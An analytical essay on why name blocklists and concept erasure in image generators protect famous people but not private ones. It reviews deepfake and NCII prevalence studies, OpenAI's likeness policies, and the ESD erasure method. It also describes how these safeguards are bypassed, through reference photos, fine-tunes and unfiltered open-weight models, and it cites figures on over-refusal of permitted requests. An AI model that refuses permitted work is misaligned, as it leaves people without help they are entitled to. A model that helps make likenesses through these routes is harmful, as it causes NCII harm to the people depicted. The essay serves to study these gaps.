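# Why name-based likeness protections in image generators cover the famous but not private individuals

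## How does an image model come to depict a particular person?

Image generators produce pictures from written descriptions, and many also edit uploaded photographs. Because they can depict real people, some providers have added protections based on names. A name blocklist makes the generator refuse or rewrite a prompt that contains a listed name. Concept erasure changes the trained model itself so that a person's name no longer produces their face.

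Suppose one user asks for a picture of a film star in a café, giving her name. Another attaches a photo of a classmate and asks for "this person in a café". A blocklist can catch the first request because the star's name is in the prompt, and erasure can degrade the likeness the model produces. Neither works on the second request, because the prompt contains no name and the face comes from the photo. The classmate is a private individual, meaning someone who is not famous and whose name and face the model has not learned to connect.

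Both pictures would be likenesses if people who know the person would recognise her in them. The law has never had a firmer test than recognition. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, reviewed lawsuits over people's images from 1858 onwards and found that courts relied on viewers' judgement. In one American case, the claim rested on a man's back tattoos, which an album cover showed on a model whose face was not visible. Their own definition also requires viewers to be unsure whether the picture represents the real person. Read strictly, this would exclude a picture that everyone knows is fake, but Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the person depicted is injured whether or not anyone is deceived.

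Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is nude or sexualised imagery of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent, whether with a camera or a generator. It doesn't have to show full nudity, and Qiwei and colleagues include attempts to remove women's hijabs. If the person is under eighteen, sexual imagery of them is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), regardless of consent. NCII must depict a real person, but some legal definitions of CSAM also cover a wholly invented child, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*.

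### How words steer the picture

Most of the research on generated likenesses concerns diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. These models are trained on very large collections of captioned pictures, much of the material gathered from the web. LAION-5B, a public collection used to train one version of the open model Stable Diffusion, holds 5.85 billion picture-caption pairs. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture and passes the result to a neural network, which learns to estimate the noise. The network also receives the caption, which a separate network called a text encoder has turned into vectors (lists of numbers).

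*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the training objective. Let ε be the noise, xₜ the noisy picture at noise level t, and c the encoded caption. The network's estimate is ε̂(xₜ, t, c), and training adjusts the network to make the squared error

‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

small on average over all the pairs. No term in this formula concerns people or names. But if the same face keeps turning up beside the same name, the name helps to predict what lies under the noise, and training favours a network that makes use of it. A name that occurs once or twice in billions of captions has almost no effect on the average.

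To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and encodes the user's prompt as vectors. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and the two steps repeat until a picture remains. At every step, the vectors enter the network through its cross-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to parts of the text. The program can strengthen the prompt's influence by combining an estimate made with the prompt and one made without it. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes this technique, called classifier-free guidance. To save computation, diffusion models commonly work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end, as *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) explains. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. With a film star's name, the pose and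 the light may change while the face stays hers, so the face must come from what the network has learned about the name.

### Why a star's name yields her face

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for an "imitation threshold", the number of training pictures of a person from which a model can produce recognisable new ones. Testing this directly would mean training many models with different numbers of pictures, at an estimated cost of ten million dollars for one much-photographed person. They instead took already trained Stable Diffusion models and compared people who appear rarely in the training data with people who appear often.

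The study covered 400 celebrities and 400 politicians. For each person, the researchers counted the training pictures that showed the person and had their name in the caption. On average, only 60% of the pictures with a person's name in the caption showed that person. The researchers then generated 1,000 images per person from prompts containing the name and used face-recognition software to score the resemblance. For people with few training pictures, the score stayed near zero. In two of the models it rose sharply at 364 pictures for celebrities and 234 for politicians, and in a third model at 527 and 369. Fifteen volunteers rated images of 40 celebrities, and their ratings agreed with the celebrity threshold in 82.5% of cases.

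*How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, covers four models and estimates the threshold at 200 to 700 pictures for faces and artistic styles together. The first version had only compared different people with one another. To address that limitation, the researchers trained models on new concepts, with picture counts below and above the estimated threshold, and found that the estimates were off by at most 10%.

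A film star far exceeds such numbers; one celebrity in the study had about 90,000 pictures. But the model could not draw one woman who appeared in 706 training pictures, well above the threshold. She was alone in only six of them. Verma and colleagues suspect that when a caption gives one name and the picture shows several faces, the model has little basis for matching the name to a face. This would also explain the lower threshold for politicians, who appeared alone in about twice as many pictures. Few private people are likely to have hundreds of photos on the open web that show them alone and are captioned with their name. A classmate's group photos would do little to teach a model her face, even if many of them were in the training data.

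A model will still draw a person when given a name it has not learned. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used the names of 1,269 people from English Wikipedia, ranging from the very famous to the obscure, and invented a similar name for each, such as Jolie Fuster for Jodie Foster. Four models drew four images for every real and invented name. When a model had learned the name, the images tended to resemble one another and the real person. Otherwise, the model generated a plausible face from demographic cues in the name, and the face tended to vary more from one image to the next.

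Alper and colleagues found that resemblance rose with fame, measured by page views, with a correlation between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model. For the least-viewed tenth of the sample, their test separated real names from invented ones about as well as random guessing would. Even these people had Wikipedia articles. The classmate has none, so typing her name would most likely produce a stranger's face.

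Some models also link a name to a face more strongly than others. For one actress, images from the SDXL models scored above 0.37 for resemblance and images from the Flux models below 0.07. The only explanations are informal guesses by users, such as that Flux's developers rewrote the captions or removed names from them. Neither study gives thresholds for the large companies' hosted systems, whose training data is mostly secret, and Verma and colleagues do not claim that their numbers apply to other models. Both studies also rely on face-recognition software, and Alper and colleagues found that its scores match human judgement less well for women and for Black and Asian people. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but the two studies found the same pattern using different methods.

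### Four routes to a likeness

The model produces the film star's picture from a name it learned in training. This route needs only text, and it works for people who appear often in the training data and are labelled correctly. Bariach and colleagues make the same point about public figures, who have many labelled pictures in public datasets. Blocklists and erasure both address this route.

A model may also reproduce a training picture almost exactly. Verma and colleagues distinguish this memorisation from imitation, where the model produces a new picture in which the person is recognisable. A memorised photo could show anyone, famous or not, but research reviewed by Mai and colleagues suggests that recoverable copies are uncommon and come mostly from pictures repeated many times in the training data.

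The classmate's face comes from a reference photo, which the generator uses as the source for a person's appearance. The model therefore doesn't need to have been trained on images of that person. The system in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) edits if a photo is attached and otherwise generates from text. Developers of such systems may explicitly aim to preserve the subject's identity, as in *Squeezing Capacity from Multimodal Large Language Models for Subject-driven Generation* (2026). Face swapping, an older form of the same method, puts a face from one picture onto a body in another. According to Qiwei and colleagues, it was the main way of making NCII with AI from about 2017 to 2022. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) report that nudification, the editing of an ordinary photograph so that the person in it appears undressed, now requires only one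 image and takes minutes.

To make a personal fine-tune, someone trains an existing model further on pictures of one person. The result can be a whole model or a small add-on file such as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which alters a limited set of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. According to Mai and colleagues, this requires a few images and consumer hardware. The thresholds of several hundred pictures apply only to a model's original training. A fine-tune links a word to a face, much as a star's name is linked to the star's face, but whoever trains it chooses the word.

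### Where a safeguard can act

Who runs the model determines what a safeguard can do about any of these routes. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, behind the provider's filters, and users reach it through a website or an app. An open-weight model is a set of files that people can download, change and run on their own machines without those filters. The table shows the stages a likeness passes through, from the training data to the place where someone posts it.

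| Point of intervention | What a safeguard can do | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out pictures, or names in captions | The provider can retrain and replace the model for every user | Copies of earlier versions stay in use |
| Model weights | Weaken or erase what a name or concept produces | Users cannot alter the weights | Users can alter the weights again |
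| Fine-tuning | Check or refuse training on pictures of a person | The provider decides whether to offer it and receives the pictures | It happens on the user's machine |
| Prompt filter | Refuse a request because of its words or its attached photo | The filter can check every request | The user can run the model without a filter |
| Output filter | Inspect the finished picture before delivery | The provider can withhold the picture | The picture is already with the user |
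| Hosting | Withdraw the model or the service | The provider can shut off access | A model-sharing site can delete its file, though not the copies |
| Distribution | Find and remove pictures that people share | Platforms can act whatever the model; the provider's records may help trace the source | Platforms can act, but tracing is harder |

The two columns differ because hosted providers and developers who release weights can see different things. A hosted provider handles the prompt, any attached photo and the result, so it can watch for abuse as it happens. Mai and colleagues point out that a developer who releases weights can't see how they are used once they are downloaded. Some developers ask for contact details and agreement to rules of use before the download, which records who took the model but doesn't control how they use it. To study that use, researchers have to rely on indirect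 signs such as download counts and the sample images that users post.

This difference matters a great deal for the classmate, because a hosted provider could apply an identity-independent safeguard, which covers any real-looking person without identifying them. For example, it could refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. But Ding and colleagues cite press findings that people had used large companies' general-purpose chatbots to turn photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, so providers' ability to see such requests has not been enough to stop them.

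Once an open-weight model has been released, most of the remaining control lies with the sites that host models and the platforms where pictures spread. Ding and colleagues add search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors, none of which needs access to the model to intervene. Hosting rules have had limited reach so far. Qiwei and colleagues report that when one model-sharing site banned models of real people, the models moved to another. Social media platforms can do more about individual pictures, since they can recognise known NCII by perceptual hashes, compact fingerprints that match visually similar images. Mai and colleagues found no equivalent for recognising a model trained to produce such pictures of a particular victim.

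## Who is depicted without consent, famous people or private ones?

Name-based protections would cover much of the problem if most people depicted without consent were famous. Some recent papers report that private people are now the main targets, but most counts of material on public websites find mostly celebrities. The studies disagree partly because they count different things, which may be videos, posts, downloadable models, requests or people.

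### Counts of public sites

Deepfakes are realistic fakes of real people made with AI, and the first large surveys of them counted videos. *Measuring and mitigating harms at the intersections of generative AI* (Brigham, 2024) summarises a 2019 survey by the company Deeptrace, which found 14,678 deepfake videos online. Nearly all were pornographic, and the pornographic ones showed only women. Qiwei and colleagues cite a 2023 report from the company Security Hero that put the pornographic share of deepfake videos at up to 98%. These figures don't show how many of the women were famous.

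Later research looked more closely at MrDeepFakes, a marketplace and forum for sexual deepfakes that closed in May 2025. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, report 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors there. The site's rules allowed only celebrities as targets. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, found little enforcement of this rule, so some private people may have appeared there too. Still, someone who wanted fakes of a colleague had a reason to go elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also describe a larger forum, which they don't name, with 104,418 posts in its deepfake section. That section allows only adults who meet one of several tests of fame as targets. Post counts from these two forums will therefore show celebrities partly because the rules require them.

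In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models instead of videos or posts. Their first sample was 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a model-sharing site that has since banned models of real people. The models were uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024, and 80% were LoRAs. Together they had 14.9 million downloads. One downloaded copy can produce thousands of images or none, so the download count doesn't show how many images were made. The models came from 2,804 users. One uploaded 975, and about half uploaded only one.

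The researchers then looked up the subjects of the 100 most downloaded models. Ninety-seven of the models depicted women, one depicted a man, and two depicted mixed groups. The subjects of 46 models were known for film and television, 25 for music, 14 for adult films and 13 for internet fame.

A second sample included Hugging Face, another large model-sharing site. Among 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models, the researchers identified 2,083 that depicted particular people, of which 2,008 (96%) depicted women. Harlan, Jo and Crockett write in *Mapping the Burden* that this 96% were modified "specifically to target and undress women", which goes further than the evidence because the figure refers only to gender. Of the celebrity models in the first sample, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had the tag "nude". These tags may understate sexual use, because Civitai's rules gave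 uploaders a reason to hide it.

Private people were unlikely to appear in either sample. The first contained only models that the uploader had labelled as celebrities, and the second left out Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads. A model trained on a classmate's photos and shared with two friends would be in neither sample. Even so, some of the "celebrities" had modest followings. More than 1,000 of the models also carried an Instagram tag, and Hawkins and colleagues describe one subject with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Their abstract refers to such users in the plural, but the results give only this one case.

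Civitai also let users offer rewards for content they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports 321 such requests for depictions of real people, of which 289 concerned women, 31 men and one a non-binary person. Only 24 of the 321 were for adult content. Some users said they wanted depictions of themselves or their spouses, so not every request for a real person's likeness is abusive.

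### The 4chan study

The claim that private people are the main targets rests largely on Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*. They studied a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, where users post a photo of someone and ask others to make sexual images of them. From 27 January to 8 March 2026, they collected 24,105 images and videos that they classed as AI-made sexual depictions of real people. Non-celebrities appeared in 55.78% of them (53.47% of the images and 60.26% of the videos).

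Mai and colleagues cite this result as 55.8% of targets, up from 4.7% in earlier studies, and conclude that nudification has shifted from public figures to people in users' own social circles. The 55.8% figure matches the original paper, although it is a share of images and videos rather than of people. The 4.7% figure is harder to check because the paper's abstract attributes it to "prior studies" that the main text does not identify.

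Even if the 4.7% is correct, the two numbers can't establish a shift. Cui and colleagues mainly compare their 4chan board with MrDeepFakes, whose rules excluded private people. The board has no such rule, so the share of private people could have been low on one site and high on the other in the same month. The researchers do give a good reason to expect a shift. Training a model on one person used to take about 20 clear photos, which made people with many pictures online easier to depict, and newer methods need only one. But nobody has yet shown the shift by measuring the same site at two different times.

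The 55.78% figure is uncertain. Cui and colleagues used a general-purpose AI model to identify celebrities and had a second copy check its answers. This system was right on 88 of 100 test images. Its 12% error rate is larger than the 5.78 points by which non-celebrities exceed half, so the majority could disappear if most of the errors were celebrities labeled as non-celebrities. The researchers also assumed that every sexual image their detector judged fully AI-generated showed a real person. If some of those images showed invented women, the system would probably have counted them as non-celebrities.

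The majority is clearer among requests, where 12,615 of the 16,876 on the board (74.75%) were for people who were not celebrities. Invented people distort this count much less, because a request usually comes with a photo of its target. But requests probably overstate the private share, because someone who wants a fake of a film star can often find an existing one. Some of the board's most active producers also refused to depict celebrities, which would have pushed the share up further.

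Cui and colleagues found the opposite when they counted models on the same board. Users had shared links to 864 sexual fine-tunes of particular people, and 98.6% depicted female celebrities. Many strangers may want a model of a film star, but hardly anyone outside the classmate's school would want one of her. Those who do want to depict her need only a photo, so they have no reason to publish a model.

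The study's definition of a celebrity also doesn't match the group that name-based protections can cover. Cui and colleagues count anyone with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform as a celebrity. A fitness coach with 12,000 followers would qualify, but she may not have the hundreds of captioned solo photos that a model seems to need before it can draw someone by name. If she doesn't, erasing her name from the model would not protect her.

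### What surveys add

Surveys count people, including victims whose images never appeared on a public site. In the largest one cited here, Umbach, Henry and colleagues questioned 16,000 people in ten countries in mid-2023. According to Brigham, 2.2% said they had been victims of synthetic intimate imagery, and 1.8% said they had victimised someone else. That 2.2% is about 350 people, and nearly all of them must have been private individuals, because very few people in any general sample are celebrities.

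In a country with 50 million adults, 2.2% would be 1.1 million people. If nine out of ten of the reports were mistaken, the remaining 110,000 people would still be more than three times the number of celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues found, even if every model showed a different celebrity. This rough calculation assumes that the sample resembles the population, but the gap is large enough that the comparison would hold even with considerable error.

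Such reports can be too low, because people can't report an image they have never heard of, or too high, because a few careless answers can considerably inflate a low rate. The survey also differs from the website counts on gender, with men reporting higher rates of victimisation than women for threats and for the making of images. This may be partly because a threat leaves nothing on a website for researchers to count.

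Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had "experienced" a sexually explicit deepfake. Neither figure measures how many were victims, because a whole year group may have heard about the same case, and a teenager could have "experienced" a deepfake by seeing it. But almost everyone in a school is a private individual.

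More than 2.3 million adult women have had intimate images shared without their consent, according to figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cited by Harlan and colleagues. The figures don't separate photographs from generated images, so they don't show how many of these women were depicted using AI.

Many of the newest figures measure activity, not the number of victims. Mai and colleagues cite a 2026 report that nudification websites receive over 40 million unique visitors a month. By one estimate, the chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, but that estimate does not separate famous people from private ones.

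### How most images can show celebrities when most victims are private

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sexual images made without consent, two film stars appear in 350 each, and 100 private people appear in three each. All the images of the film stars end up on public websites, where fans copy and collect them. Only one in ten images of the private people reaches a public website, because the rest stay in group chats or on their makers' computers.

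| Unit | Film stars | Private people | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Images on public websites | 700 | 30 | 4% |
| People depicted | 2 | 100 | 98% |

A researcher who counted images on public websites would correctly report that 96% show celebrities, even though a survey that reached everyone would find that 98% of victims are private individuals. Private people make up a much smaller share of the public images than of the victims because each film star appears in so many images and most images of private people never become public.

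The 4chan data shows the first effect clearly. Cui and colleagues identified 2,700 different celebrities, and the ten most common accounted for 15.71% of all the celebrity images and videos, an average of roughly 170 items each. The researchers did not count the private people, but about 13,400 items showed non-celebrities. If there were only 2,700 private people, each would appear in about five items on average. Cui and colleagues say that each appears in only a small number, although they give no average. Private people were therefore probably a majority of the people depicted on the board, and perhaps a larger majority than their 55.78% share of items suggests.

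There is less evidence about images that never become public. On 4chan, one celebrity appeared in 38 threads, while images of private people rarely left the thread where someone had requested them. Users also posted invitations to closed groups on messaging services, which the researchers did not enter. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI. Three admitted to making non-consensual intimate images, and their targets included people they knew, celebrities and strangers. The interviews can't provide a rate, especially as the interviewers recruited from communities that forbid such images.

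Most victims are therefore very likely private people, but whether most images depict private people depends on where the images are shared. Celebrities predominate on sites that favour them, private people have a slim and uncertain majority on one board that accepts anyone as a subject, and no one has reliably counted what circulates in private. It is plausible that abuse has moved from famous people to private ones, but the figures of 4.7% and 55.8% don't prove it.

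### Harm to famous and private victims

In a 2022 study by Fido, Rao and Harper, which Brigham summarises, people considered sexual deepfakes of celebrities less harmful and less criminal than those of private individuals. The study measured opinions, not what either group experiences. Some observers may assume that fame brings such treatment with it, or that nobody will believe a fake of a film star is real. Even if nobody believed the images, they would not be harmless. Qiwei and colleagues point out that prominent forums already label their deepfakes as fake, which has not protected the people in them.

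Celebrities are harmed partly by the number of images and how long they stay available. Cui and colleagues found that the original hosts had deleted most of the sexual models that 4chan users shared, but copies remained available elsewhere. Fame doesn't guarantee a remedy. Twomey, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *What do you expect?*, analysed public statements by targeted celebrities and examined the technical and social obstacles they faced in seeking help. A study of this kind leaves out celebrities who stay silent about such images.

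A private person's images may reach far fewer people, but those people are more likely to know her. In their review of earlier research, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro list extortion, harassment, stalking and humiliation in victims' immediate social circles as harms. They link harassment and stalking to the identifying details that often accompany the images. Some producers in the 4chan study asked requesters for the woman's name and how they knew her, which is one way such details become attached.

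Studies have also found post-traumatic stress, anxiety, depression and isolation among people whose intimate images were shared without consent. Brigham lists these effects, but most of the studies she cites predate today's image generators. These studies suggest what victims of generated images may suffer, but not how often or how severely.

Private victims also tend to have less help. Cui and colleagues argue that celebrities can draw on press attention and greater resources, while private people often have neither and may keep quiet to protect their privacy. Many have to rely on the reporting forms of the platforms where the images appear. Harlan and colleagues examined these forms on seven large platforms and found them burdensome and unclear. They also cite a study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which 95% of the survivors interviewed were dissatisfied with how platforms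 responded.

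## How do name blocklists work, and whom can they list?

A hosted provider can partly protect a film star by refusing requests that contain her name. In the simplest version, a program standardizes the prompt, for example by removing capitalization and accents, and searches it for every name on a list. If it finds one, it blocks the request before it reaches the image model. This exact matching is fast and always gives the same result for the same text. But it ignores meaning, so it blocks a request for a café named after the star and allows a description that identifies her without naming her.

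### From the prompt to a refusal

Some providers therefore add a language model that reads the whole request. OpenAI did this with DALL·E 3, an image generator that people used through the chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT could refuse a request, and OpenAI also ran text blocklists and classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as allowed and forbidden. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports that the system's written instructions included translating requests into English and suggesting different images instead of making ones of politicians or famous people. Translation probably helped the blocklists too, since it would turn a name typed in another script into a spelling on the list.

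ChatGPT could also rewrite a request. Given a test prompt for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, it replaced his name with "a political leader" and kept the scene. It changed LeBron James to "a professional basketball player". The user still gets a picture, but it should show someone else.

A blocklist can't stop a model from drawing a public figure when the prompt contains no name to match. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes did this, for instance when asked for a famous pop star, and added a classifier that looked for public figures in the finished pictures. In *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), a podcast discussion, the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles describes the same problem with models trained heavily on one celebrity, where a generic prompt can return someone who looks very like that celebrity.

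It then ran two tests of the whole system. In the first, a language model wrote 500 prompts asking for public figures. The early version produced a public figure in 2.5% of the images, and the release version in none. The early version already had some safeguards, so the difference doesn't show what the blocklist achieved on its own. The second test used 500 early-user prompts that had seemed likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the rest produced images without one.

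Language models also refuse requests that they should accept. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of a later generator on conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat its safeguards. Letting the chat model refuse requests raised the share of tests without a forbidden image from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that the system accepted from 94.1% to 85.6%. These figures cover all of OpenAI's content rules, including those on violence and hateful imagery, so they don't measure name filtering separately.

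Checks on the finished picture now catch much of the forbidden content. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test in which the company generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader judged 685 of them to be violations. The prompt filters would have caught 77.2% of the 685, the image checks 87.3%, and both together 96.1%. The test covered every kind of forbidden content, not just likenesses.

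### How a name gets onto a list

A provider that lists people by fame has to decide who is famous enough. OpenAI based its decision on its experience with an earlier generator, its own search for risks and the results from early users. It examined more than 100,000 requests from those users, found about 3,500 images containing public figures, and extended its blocklist. This process favours people the reviewers can recognise. If one of the images had shown the classmate, the reviewers would not have known who she was.

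A list of politicians is easier to define than a list of famous people, because a provider can take the names of ministers, members of parliament and candidates from public records and update them after each election. The DALL·E 3 instructions mentioned politicians separately from famous people, but it isn't known whether OpenAI compiled its list this way.

OpenAI tried to stop its DALL·E models from generating any image of a public figure. When it launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it stopped blocking adult public figures and applied the same content rules to them as to people in uploaded photographs, including rules on erotic and violent material. It still sought to block photorealistic images of public figures under eighteen, and adults could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI said the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

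Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the opt-out in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). The company did not want to judge who was "important enough" for protection, so it opened the list to "anyone who can be depicted by our models". However, a model can't depict a user's classmate from her name if it hasn't learned that name. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* offers the opt-out form specifically to public figures. The same policy forbids users to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent, which covers the classmate, but a list of names can't enforce this rule.

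An opt-out also works only for people who know about it and use it. Two weeks after the GPT-4o launch, a comment published by UTS (2025), an Australian university, suggested that politicians had either chosen not to opt out or did not know they could. It gave no count of those who had opted out.

OpenAI set stricter rules for its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the system would not make videos of public figures from text, and would block videos of any other real person unless that person had agreed through a feature called cameo. To use cameo, people recorded their own face and voice and chose who could make videos of them. At least on paper, this made the use of a person's likeness opt-in rather than opt-out.

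Users made many videos of dead celebrities and historical figures, including Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X (WYSU, 2025). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* describes the launch policy as an opt-out for celebrities, which doesn't match OpenAI's own account.

Who received protection then depended on who complained. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful videos (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos*, 2025). The company said that representatives and estates could ask it not to use a person's likeness. Fortune (2025) noted that it was unclear who would count as a public or historical figure, or whether each family would have to apply separately. TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI* reported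 that videos of Michael Jackson and the television painter Bob Ross stayed up, and pointed out that King was extremely well known and had an estate with resources.

These rules no longer apply to a current product because OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026. In its account of ChatGPT Images 2.0, published the same month, the company treats sexual and political deepfakes of real people as violations but gives no separate rule for named public figures. It doesn't mention the opt-out list either, so we can't tell from that document whether the 2025 policy still applies.

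Google, Midjourney, Meta and xAI set their own rules, so OpenAI's record doesn't show what theirs are. Meta briefly moved in the opposite direction. In the July 2026 podcast, Renée DiResta recalls a notification inviting her to create pictures of people by tagging their Instagram accounts, using each account's public photos. Each account name is unique and the photos supply the face, so such a feature can depict private people whom the model has never learned. DiResta believed that Meta had withdrawn it after a creators' guild complained. Redmiles adds that people were still using xAI's tools for nudification after the company had spoken of new technical controls.

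### Why the list can't include everyone

Most private people share their name with others. Suppose the classmate shares her full name with 1,999 other people and asks a provider to block it. The filter would then block birthday cards for all of them, and a novelist could not illustrate a character with that name. Famous people have namesakes too, but when a prompt contains a film star's full name, the user most likely means the star. The provider can't assume that an ordinary name refers to one particular person.

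A blocklist's operator could try to distinguish private people who share a name by collecting dates of birth, home towns or photographs. Prompts rarely contain such details, so most of this information wouldn't help the filter, but it would make the list more sensitive. A celebrity's presence on a blocklist reveals very little about her. A private woman, however, may ask for protection because a former partner has threatened her, and a leak would expose her request. Even without a leak, the former partner could infer from a refused prompt that someone with her name was on the list. Scrambling the stored names would offer limited protection, because anyone who obtained the file and knew the scrambling method could test likely names against it.

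The provider would also need to check that the person asking was the person named. A film star's agent can usually prove this easily. Verifying millions of private people would require collecting their identity documents, and the resulting list would do almost nothing to stop the generator from producing their likenesses.

Blocking the classmate's name would most likely only stop the model from drawing someone else. She would be as exposed as before, because someone with her photo doesn't need to type her name.

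Blocking the classmate's name could still help her in one minor case. Some generators can write legible text, so a user could ask for a fake poster with her name on it. A blocklist could stop that poster even if the face looked nothing like hers. This might spare her some harassment, but it would protect her name rather than her likeness.

### What blocklists do well

A blocklist can work immediately for people whose faces a model has learned, and it takes very little computing. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. At that scale, comparing each prompt with a list of names takes far less computing than having a large model examine every picture. A provider can add a name within minutes, without retraining anything.

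A name blocklist is easy to audit. Someone with access to the list can read it, see who is missing and test each entry. If the filter refuses a harmless prompt, an engineer can find the entry that caused it, which is much harder with a classifier whose decision depends on millions of learned numbers. Outsiders benefit less, because they would need to see the list or run their own tests. Redmiles says her research found very little public information on how well providers evaluate their safeguards.

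The people on these lists need protection, because sexual images of well-known women are non-consensual intimate imagery, whatever the women's fame or income. A few celebrities appear in so many of these images, as on the 4chan board, that even a short list can block the easiest way to make a large number of them on a hosted service. The list can't affect models that people run themselves.

Political deception is another strong reason to list names. A false picture of a head of government can mislead people who have no easy way to check it. Bariach and colleagues cite generated pictures of Pope Francis meeting "satanic priests", which fed conspiracy theories online. A blocklist stops all pictures of the pope, so no one has to judge whether a particular one is deceptive. It also stops satire and classroom illustrations, and OpenAI gave such uses as its reason for relaxing the rule in 2025.

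### Why protection began with the famous

In 2023 OpenAI explained its measures by citing a recent increase in AI-generated images of public figures, which had raised concerns about disinformation, consent and misrepresentation. It didn't single out elections, but it probably had them in mind, since a US presidential election was thirteen months away.

The influence of organised representatives is also well documented, at least for Sora. MPR News (2025) reports that OpenAI released new policies in October 2025 in response to concerns from Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies. The actor Bryan Cranston and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA had pressed for changes, and some agencies sent opt-out notices on behalf of their clients. The classmate has no agent or union to do this for her. A private person can complain, but a provider is unlikely to rewrite its policy over one complaint from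 someone unknown.

Avoiding lawsuits is a plausible motive for listing names, though none of OpenAI's system cards gives it as a reason. Celebrities have sued over much less direct uses of their appearance than AI-generated images. In 2019 the singer Ariana Grande sued a clothing company for using a model who allegedly looked "strikingly similar" to her, one of several look-alike cases that Bariach and colleagues describe. Public figures' images have commercial value, which publicity rights protect in many US states. The legal scholar Kate Klonick compares the situation with the early internet, when the music and film industries sued file-sharing services. In her view, property-based rights come first because they are the easiest to enforce and large interest groups have money at stake. Her argument is about how the law develops, so it isn't evidence of any provider's motives.

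Testing probably also influenced whom OpenAI chose to protect. To check its DALL·E 3 safeguards, OpenAI had a language model write prompts asking for public figures, then used GPT-4 and human reviewers to identify the faces in the resulting images. Both steps depend on the person being famous. Neither GPT-4 nor a reviewer could have named the classmate, so the test would have counted a picture of her as a success for the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say that testing affected its choice, but a company can more easily set targets for a harm it can measure.

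A simpler explanation is that a list of famous names covered most of the risk when image generators accepted only text. DALL·E 3, as OpenAI described it in 2023, took a text prompt and returned a picture. Such a system can depict only the people it has learned, and few of them are private individuals. GPT-4o's image generator, released in March 2025, also accepted pictures as input, which a list of names can't check. By September 2026, OpenAI was promoting Images 2.5 as better at preserving the subjects of reference photos.

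## What does erasing a celebrity change inside a model?

A name blocklist leaves the model able to draw a film star, whereas concept erasure changes how the model responds to her name. If a developer edits an open-weight model like this before releasing it, the change is part of the downloaded model and works without a prompt filter. But erasure also starts from a name, including in the two methods that much of the later work builds on.

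### Two ways to separate a name from a face

In 2023 Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which retrains the network that estimates the noise in a picture. Let x be the noisy picture and c the encoded name of the film star. (A text encoder produces several vectors for a name, but one is enough to follow the argument.) The original network can make two estimates, ε(x, c) with the name and ε(x) with no prompt. The difference between them is the name's contribution, which steers the picture toward the star's face. ESD trains a copy of the network to give a different estimate when it receives the name:

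ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here η is a positive number that sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original network estimates the noise at one point in the picture as 0.50 without a prompt and 0.62 with the name, so the name contributes 0.12. If η is 1, the copy learns to output 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38. Ordinary guidance adds the name's contribution to strengthen a prompt, whereas ESD subtracts it, so the name steers the picture away from the celebrity. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) calls this negative guidance.

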